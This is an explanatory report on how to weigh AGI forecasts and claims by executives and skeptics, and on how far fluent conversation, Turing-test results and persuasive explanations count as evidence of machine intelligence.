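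Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved his estimate furthest. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner. In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could come in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April he had said that models still don't update their knowledge from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic logical mistakes. He considers solving these problems essential for AGI, so his forecast implies that researchers will solve them in two or three years.

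Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name AGI, wrote on his blog in late 2011 that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated the forecast in 2023, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* reported. He now applies it to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* also describes his test, in which a system would first have to pass all the typical tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months searching for weak points, and it would qualify if they found none.

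Legg's 50% covered seventeen years in 2011, but as of September 2026 only a little over two of them remain. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 4% a year, or about 9% for the time left. He may always have expected most of the chance to fall near the end, or he may have come to expect faster progress. "Minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

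On September 16, 2026, Legg said he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that he had gone up to 65% amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which outsiders had not yet checked. The report doesn't quote him, so this number is less certain than the earlier ones. If it's right, the change is moderate. His odds went from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, which is the right response to evidence a little under twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't.

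### Claims that it has arrived

In spring 2026, Brockman described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected the rest within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). At Astra's launch on September 3, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people looking back in a few years might date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. He was claiming that AGI had arrived, but with more hedging than most headlines suggested. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

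Jensen Huang of Nvidia has announced AGI twice. In spring 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved it, by a definition that requires only that an agent create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. On September 7 he wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He had presumably changed his definition since the spring.

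Elon Musk's claim concerns superintelligence, a much higher bar than AGI. On November 22 he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. The "Singularity" is a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people. Musk was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that an Anthropic mathematician had just proved with the company's model Claude. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post.

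Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued on the same day that the proof exceeds the intellectual difficulty of nearly every other field, so a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in those fields. He thinks the remaining obstacles are specialized knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation. But these are a large part of what separates a good surgeon or engineer from a clever beginner, so even if Wang is right, AI could still be a long way from matching professionals at their work.

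People who agree that AGI is here also disagree by years about when it arrived. Agüera y Arcas declared in 2023 that it had already arrived, and later told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, "We got AGI when we started to have language".

### What the skeptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk within hours in a post that NDTV (2026) quotes in full. He wrote that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, which means driving without human help in all conditions, even though Musk has billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. LeCun added that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

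Driving ability is weak evidence about a language model, which nobody built to drive. One user fairly replied to LeCun that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training, but that is only about 100,000 waking hours, and "billions of hours" is at least ten thousand times as much. LeCun's underlying point, that people pick up new skills from far less experience, therefore still holds. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach similarly complained to Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet. Neither LeCun nor Bach said when this would change.

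In a talk in October 2025, Marcus called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" and said that users credit them with human-like abilities they don't have. He also argued that improvement from more data and computation is only an observed trend, and one that has begun to fade. According to Expansión, he rejected the label AGI for Astra because he saw no evidence that it had the full range of abilities required. After the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it for months. That standard is too strict, because a doctoral student may need years of guidance and nobody doubts that the student has general intelligence. Claude's need for guidance is better evidence that it lacked the autonomy to do the work alone.

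Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has put AGI about a decade away because he thinks the current designs for AI agents aren't close to general ability. He has also pointed out that the same models can solve complex mathematics and fail at "some very dumb problems". Hassabis also sees both impressive abilities and serious gaps in these systems, but he expects researchers to close the gaps several years sooner than Karpathy does.

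### What surveys can tell us

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with its report on the future of the field in March 2025. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. It asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% answered that this was unlikely or very unlikely.

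The survey question wasn't about dates, so this figure doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far off, though people often cite it as evidence of that. A respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could have answered "very unlikely". The meaning of "current approaches" is also unclear. The first reasoning model came out while the panel was working, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on checked answers as a current approach and others as a new one. If it counts as new, respondents who doubted scaling could be right even if reasoning models do become AGI.

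The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which themes to answer. Only 36%, or about 170 people, answered the report's questions on another theme, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share was similar for AGI, roughly 130 people make up the 76%. The report's list of what current systems lack is probably more useful than the percentage. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions long-term planning, continuous learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Memory and continuous learning are also on Hassabis's list.

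In early 2026, the combined forecast of nearly 2,000 contributors to Metaculus, a forecasting platform where anyone can submit predictions, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion. In 2020, the platform's median forecast was about fifty years away. The contributors are people who enjoy forecasting, and they aren't a representative sample of AI researchers or any other group.

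Some forecasts come in two parts, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and says that, if it does, there is a 50% chance it arrives by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then

$$P(\text{by 2050}) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by 2050} \mid \text{before 2100}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

This forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2050, so a headline saying that the forecaster expects it by then would be wrong. The overall chance reaches 50% only at some later date, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

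This multiplication works for one person, but it needn't work for the medians of a panel. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

The medians in the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the panel's median for 2050 is 30%, because the person with the median answer to one question doesn't have the median answer to the other. With different individual answers, the 2050 median could be above 40%. Calculating a panel's overall forecast for 2050 therefore requires the individual answers.

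### Which predictions have failed

Among the optimists, Musk has made the forecast that most clearly failed. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to Minval.az's *Маск*. He later repeated the first forecast, giving the end of 2025 as his guess. Marcus publicly bet against it in *\$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to \$10 million. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had already offered to bet against an earlier AGI forecast of his in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you \$500,000 that you’re wrong*. No system was smarter than every human by the end of 2025, and Musk moved his forecast to the end of 2026. His announcement in November would make that forecast correct, but only by his own judgment.

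*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from early 2025, has AGI arriving in 2027. Its team has graded its own predictions more carefully. In February 2026 they estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected, and they moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Observer notes that they had predicted the uneven progress of AI agents well. Agents improved enormously at research and coding, while consumer products struggled.

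So Marcus was right about 2025, but predicting that AGI won't arrive soon is an easy way to build a good record. Someone who says "not this year" every January will be right until the year it arrives, and will have given no warning of it. Predictions that particular tasks will stay hard are more informative because they can be proved wrong sooner, and several already have been.

In 2022, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* challenged people who expected AGI soon. The offer listed achievements including a score above 80% on every subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a robot that could unload a dishwasher at near-human speed, and Tesla driving software that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Soon afterwards, AI scores jumped on a set of competition mathematics problems, and one of the people offering the bet put his chance of winning by 2026 at only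 about 50%. He said he now considered those problems relatively easy, and he moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. His reassessment of the problems could be a sensible correction or an excuse, but he made it after looking at them himself, having previously relied on other people's statements that they were hard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, wrote that one week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post. In these few cases, forecasters tended to predict broad human-level ability too early and solutions to hard problems with checkable answers too late. If this pattern holds, a surprising proof is weaker evidence that AGI will arrive early than it first seems.

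### A forecast with terms

Marcus's bet with Brundage covers both kinds of task. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of its ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four tasks as ordinary adult abilities, two as expert ones and four as the limits of the most capable people:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; master the basics of almost any new video game |
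| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that software can verify |

The two men left out tasks that need a body, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost; they suggest a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work. Using a separate system for each task won't count. If Brundage loses, he donates \$20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he donates \$2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure that AI will manage eight tasks to take Brundage's side. But both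 have promised to donate whatever happens, so only the choice of charity is at stake. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win. Even if AI does everything else, he needs at least one of the Pulitzer-caliber books, the Oscar-caliber screenplays or the Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. The months of human guidance that Marcus describes would probably disqualify the Riemann proof. As for books and screenplays, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* in late November that AI systems remain "remarkably bad" at writing. When the bet was new, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page listed a 99% chance that AI would be able to reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, so Marcus could win even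 if AI had done most of the tasks.

Some of the bet's terms are easier to check than others. For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage later suggested a test on 20 papers, all of which the AI would have to convert correctly. Deciding whether a screenplay is Oscar-caliber is more subjective, and the judges have broad discretion. Still, the bet has a date, a list of tasks and people to decide the outcome, while none of the claims by Brockman, Huang or Musk came with all three.

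### How much incentives should count

Almost everyone quoted here benefits from being believed. Brockman spoke at a product launch, and Huang sells the chips that train and run the models. Anthropic made its Riemann announcement in the week of its stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic mathematician claims to have solved 167-year-old math problem with Claude*. Hassabis has a different motive. He has said he chose some of his urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously.

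For years OpenAI also had a contractual reason to declare AGI early. Its former agreement with Microsoft would have limited Microsoft's rights to its technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which gave Microsoft a reason to dispute such a claim. Now that this provision is gone, Brockman no longer has that motive to exaggerate, but he can also announce an "AGI era" without anyone holding the company to it. Siegler concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

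Commercial interest doesn't always favor bold claims. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* describes an April 2026 interview in which Huang argued that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China and resisted the idea that the next few years of AI are especially critical. He had told Fridman shortly before that AGI was already here, but both positions suited Nvidia.

Skeptics have interests too. Marcus's reputation depends heavily on his argument that LLMs fall short, so conceding AGI would hurt him more than it would hurt someone who had never written about it. Two-thirds of the AAAI respondents were academics, and many academic projects would matter less if scaling alone were enough. Legg's remark that AGI hasn't arrived is harder to interpret, because his employer would like people to think AGI is close but is unlikely to want OpenAI to reach it first.

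An executive's incentive to announce AGI can make the announcement much weaker evidence without making the claim less likely than it was before. Suppose, using invented percentages, that we initially give a 20% chance that a new model is AGI by some agreed definition. An executive with nothing to gain might announce AGI 80% of the time if the model is AGI and 10% of the time if it isn't. The announcement is then eight times as likely if the claim is true, so our 20% should rise to 67%. An executive with a product to sell might announce AGI 90% of the time if the model is AGI and 60% of the time if it isn't. That announcement is only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true, so our 20% should rise only to 27%. The same reasoning applies to a skeptic who would deny that the model was AGI whether or not it was.

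For the same reason, we should give more weight to statements that go against a speaker's interest. When Wang called the Riemann proof a turning point, he was praising a rival's model, and Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* notes that Meta's own models are behind. He is therefore somewhat more credible than an Anthropic executive would be, though he also has an interest in the claim because he runs a lab named for superintelligence. Huang's concession that his agents couldn't build Nvidia deserves less weight, because it flatters Nvidia. None of these motives affects results that outsiders can check, such as the scores of OpenAI's Astra, which ARC Prize tested itself.

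## Fluent conversation and prose as evidence of intelligence

Most people form their opinion of AI by using a chatbot, not by reading forecasts. When it gives a sensible reply in good prose, they conclude that something intelligent produced it. That conclusion would usually be right if a person had written the reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to Descartes, who held that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to use words appropriately in an unlimited variety of situations. He thought a machine might produce particular words in response to particular triggers, but could not reply appropriately to whatever someone said to it.

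Someone who can discuss kidney disease for an hour, with interruptions, has almost certainly studied it, since faking the conversation would be harder than learning the subject. An LLM is trained on a great deal of text by people who had studied kidney disease, so it could sound knowledgeable as an actor playing a surgeon does, because somebody else knew the medicine. The model might also have learned a good deal of the medicine itself, but we can't tell whether it has from how its prose sounds.

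### Turing's game and ELIZA

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Turing meant the questions to cover almost anything, so that the conversation would test many abilities at once. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. His imaginary respondent declines to write the sonnet, takes about thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. As Freire and colleagues point out, Turing did not claim that winning the game would logically guarantee thought. He predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

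Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, showed in 1966 that a simple program can give an impression of understanding. His program ELIZA searched the user's message for a keyword and applied a rule attached to it. In its best-known role, as a psychotherapist, it could turn "I am unhappy at work" into "How long have you been unhappy at work?" by copying the end of the sentence into a template. If it found no keyword, it gave a stock reply such as "Please go on". The program contained no information about work or unhappiness, but people confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

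Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues propose a related term, "linguistic pareidolia", for the tendency to perceive a mind behind text that resembles human communication, much as people see faces in clouds. The comparison is slightly loaded, because we know that clouds have no faces, while whether LLMs have minds is in dispute. Freire and colleagues do accept that attributing a mind to such text needn't be mistaken. They also discuss the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who observe that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. The persistence is good evidence that LLMs do much more than ELIZA did, but it leaves open whether they have the understanding that users attribute to them.

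### A modern Turing test

For decades no program came close to winning Turing's game. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online version in which people judged GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human in 49.7% of games, and judged real humans to be human in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled repeat in which the figures were 54% and 67%. Each judge in the repeat talked to only one partner at a time, which makes the test easier for the machine because the judge can't compare it directly with a person.

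Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the harder three-party version of the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which Chen and colleagues cite in their *Nature* comment. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which was human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, and analyzed 1,023 games. If interrogators guessed at random, the AI would win 50% of games.

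Every LLM received the rules of the game, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. For some games Jones and Bergen added a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves off full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

| AI system | Wins against undergraduates | Wins against online workers | Overall |
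|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the human almost three times out of four when it used the persona, and about one time in three when it didn't. The network's parameters were the same in both cases, so the 37-point gap can't reflect a difference in underlying ability. If anything, the persona required the model to display less knowledge, and it made the replies sound less like an AI system's.

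Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result. They argue that a developer could train the persona into the model permanently, and that a model is capable partly because a prompt can change its behavior so easily. They add that although a system may fail for superficial reasons, it can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person does. ELIZA's 23% win rate partly supports them, since ELIZA relies on such tricks and lost most of its games. But the median game had only eight messages. If half came from the model and most had fewer than five words, a typical win depended on about twenty words.

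The interrogators' questions also differed from Turing's. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's style to justify their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA human because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the more accurate reasons for calling it human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

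The scores at the bottom of the table are the strongest reason to agree. GPT-4o could write working programs and explain a tax form, but it did no better than ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s. The 2023 experiment had a similar result, with ELIZA at 22% and GPT-3.5 at 20%. Turing's threshold is also fairly low. It lets judges identify the machine correctly 70% of the time, so the machine needs to win only 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 passes even without a persona, and ELIZA misses by seven points.

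Critics of LLMs no longer dispute that they can pass the Turing test. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a skeptical paper, accepts that leading models routinely do, sometimes more reliably than people. Readers can still tell human and LLM writing apart to some extent in some kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), people judged whether a human or an LLM had written a justification for a choice, and their accuracy was above chance but below 75%.

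### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text could teach a system what the text means. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying to one islander in place of the other. It handles small talk well. When she describes a catapult she designed for coconuts, the octopus can reply with praise, because similar messages drew praise before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send, since it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

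This argument depends on defining meaning as a link between words and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends. A system that receives only words has access to only one side of that link. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its text came with other data. Labs now train models on images and on the results of running code, so the octopus analogy no longer fits them exactly.

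The phrase "stochastic parrot", which Chen and colleagues tried to answer, comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They also explained why text put together without reference to meaning convinces people. Readers automatically imagine an author who is trying to tell them something, even when the text has no such author.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, which first appeared in 2023, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of the language itself, such as making "are" agree with "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet are missing". Functional competence is using language in the world, which also takes reasoning, general knowledge, social judgment and keeping track of a situation. If someone puts their keys in a coat and takes the coat to the cleaner's,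 saying where the keys are takes functional competence. Some patients who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. This shows that grammar and reasoning are separate abilities in people, though it doesn't prove that they are separate in an LLM, which has a very different structure.

### Does predicting text require knowledge of the world?

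In 2022, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that statistics amount to understanding in any testable sense, and in 2023 he declared that AGI had already arrived. The usual case for the first claim starts from the training objective. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too ___", a network that gives "small" and "big" equal chances incurs a loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ on the missing word, while one that gives "small" a 95% chance incurs only about 0.05. Training therefore favors whatever internal machinery gets such words right, and it is hard to see how a network could keep lowering its loss over billions of sentences without some record of how trophies and suitcases behave. However, a simpler pattern may predict the word nearly as well, since "small" might just be common after "fit" and "suitcase".

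In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", and found that LLMs could still recover the meaning. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". Simple word associations can't easily explain this, because the model can't rely on which content words usually occur together and has to use the structure that remains. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept the term "pattern matching" for this ability, but they disagree with the researchers who coined "stochastic parrot" about how much pattern matching can achieve.

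Both sides made predictions, and the one that failed most clearly came from the octopus side. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the prompt "Three plus five equals", and it didn't complete it correctly. They argued that no model trained purely on text could. Within months OpenAI described GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text but did two-digit addition almost perfectly after seeing a few examples in its input. A current model will also give the islander reasonable advice about the bear. Defenders of the octopus argument can reply that the model still doesn't know what a bear is, but then their claim no longer implies anything about how the model will answer.

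The warning about readers has held up much better. LLMs still produce some false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, and people still have trouble telling them apart. Text prediction did produce far more than grammar, as Agüera y Arcas would expect, but it has not been enough by itself. R1-Zero's big improvement in mathematics came from reinforcement learning on checked answers. This best fits the view of Mahowald and colleagues, who expected text prediction to deliver formal competence but thought functional competence would often need special training or extra components.

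### What readers infer from an explanation

An LLM can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so it matters what readers infer from the explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this on 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most lacked the expertise to check. In the experiments on length, 179 people saw long explanations, short ones or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

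Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability can be measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' own output probabilities scored much higher, at about 75% to 78%, so the network contained useful information about its errors that was missing from its ordinary prose. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated explanations whose wording matched those probabilities ("I am not sure" when the probability was low), readers' judgments improved.

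Reasoning models add a second kind of text, their intermediate tokens. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, paid high-school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek R1 to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

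| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Intermediate tokens | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the intermediate tokens | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that intermediate tokens make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. Only the one-sided argument raised it, by four points. Each figure comes from roughly 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce gaps of seven points, and no difference from the first row in the right-hand column is larger than that. The rise in accepted right answers is about twice as large and therefore more believable. If it's real, the intermediate tokens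 helped people a little.

Their stronger evidence of misplaced trust is in the ratings of helpfulness. When participants thought the intermediate tokens had helped them see how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the tokens unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged correctly 67% of the time. They most often gave the "helpful" rating to the one-sided argument, which a different model had generated after R1 had already answered. It could not have been a record of how R1 got there. (Whether the intermediate tokens are such a record is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

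The conversational format may itself add some credibility. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in two experiments that compared answers presented as a chatbot's with text presented as an online encyclopedia's. But *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, which compared health advice, reports that the LLM format did not raise credibility overall and that participants rated true information well above misinformation in every format. Readers with some relevant knowledge can apparently judge accuracy to some extent.

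### The same verdict by a different route

An answer can also be right and still mislead us about how the model got it. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable. They compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose experts follow a written procedure. The models flagged between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard called unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and two models rated about a third of those unreliable.

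Then Loru and colleagues removed the pages and gave the models only each site's web address. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Apparently most of the verdict came from associations with the site's name. That isn't unreasonable, since a well-read person could also rate a famous newspaper without opening it. But a detailed explanation of such a verdict, citing the page's tone and sourcing, would mislead readers about what produced it.

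Fifty volunteers in Rome and a group of Gemini agents chose and ranked five of six criteria, read pages from Italian news sites and judged the sites. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, while the volunteers often placed it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted. So the models resembled the experts, not the ordinary readers, in both their verdicts and their stated criteria.

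The experiment doesn't establish the much broader conclusion that one of the researchers drew in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates". A model's ranking of its criteria is also model output, and may not describe the model's process any better than an explanation does. Nobody measured how the volunteers reached their verdicts either. The contrast is also harder to defend because the volunteers gave so much weight to good writing, the same cue that makes LLM output persuasive.

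### Literary prose

Literature should be a harder test of fluency, because experts look for more than correct and pleasant sentences. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. All received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which were written by humans. No writer judged their own work.

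The expert readers preferred the human passages by a wide margin. The reported odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, which means they chose the model's passage a little over a quarter of the time. General readers leaned slightly towards the models.

Next, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to produce the original passage from the description. They left the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data. After this training, the experts chose the model's version 58% of the time for quality and 74% for fidelity to the author's style, and general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. An AI detector flagged 3% of these passages, compared with 97% of the earlier model passages. Much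 of what the experts had disliked was apparently the model's clichéd default style, which the extra training removed at a median cost of \$81 per author.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers who learned they had preferred AI text said that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. This is a fair objection to treating prose as evidence of a mind, since very different processes could produce the same page, though it might also look like moving the goalposts.

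The result covers only short passages. Someone else supplied the plot and characters, and Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the models of the time couldn't keep a story coherent over thousands of words. Critics such as Mowshowitz still find fault with the prose of models that haven't had special training, but his is one experienced user's opinion, and there is little controlled evidence on the newest models. A developer can greatly improve a model's prose by training it on one novelist's books, but nobody would expect that training to make the model better at physics. The persona prompt similarly improved conversation.

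### How much weight fluency deserves

Fluency is now weak evidence of intelligence because we would often see it in systems without broad ability too, just as we might well hear an executive announce AGI whether or not it was true. Suppose we give a new model a 20% chance of having some broad ability, and 99% of systems with that ability can hold a fluent conversation. If only 1% of systems without it could do so, as people might have assumed before LLMs, a fluent conversation would raise our estimate to 96%. If 95% of them can, which is closer to the situation now, it raises our estimate only to about 21%. These percentages are invented, but the drop from the first estimate to the second doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Failing to hold a conversation would still count against the ability, lowering our estimate from 20% to about 5%.

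Fluency still separates LLMs from nearly everything that came before them. ELIZA can't answer a follow-up question, which counts against the view that it and GPT-6 Astra are the same kind of trick. But fluency barely distinguishes Astra from GPT-4.5 or a small free model, since all of them write smooth prose. An expert can still tell these models apart in a long conversation by asking hard questions and checking the answers.

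## Benchmark scores of reasoning models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers can give to different models. A high score directly shows only that a model did well on those tasks. To support a claim about general ability, a benchmark must use tasks that are new to the model, since otherwise the score may reflect memory. Any comparison with humans requires testing ordinary people under similar conditions. The score must also predict what the model can do outside the test. We trust driving tests because decades of experience have shown that most people who pass go on to drive acceptably. AI benchmarks often last only a year or two before models reach the top scores, which leaves little time to collect such evidence.

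### The ARC-AGI series

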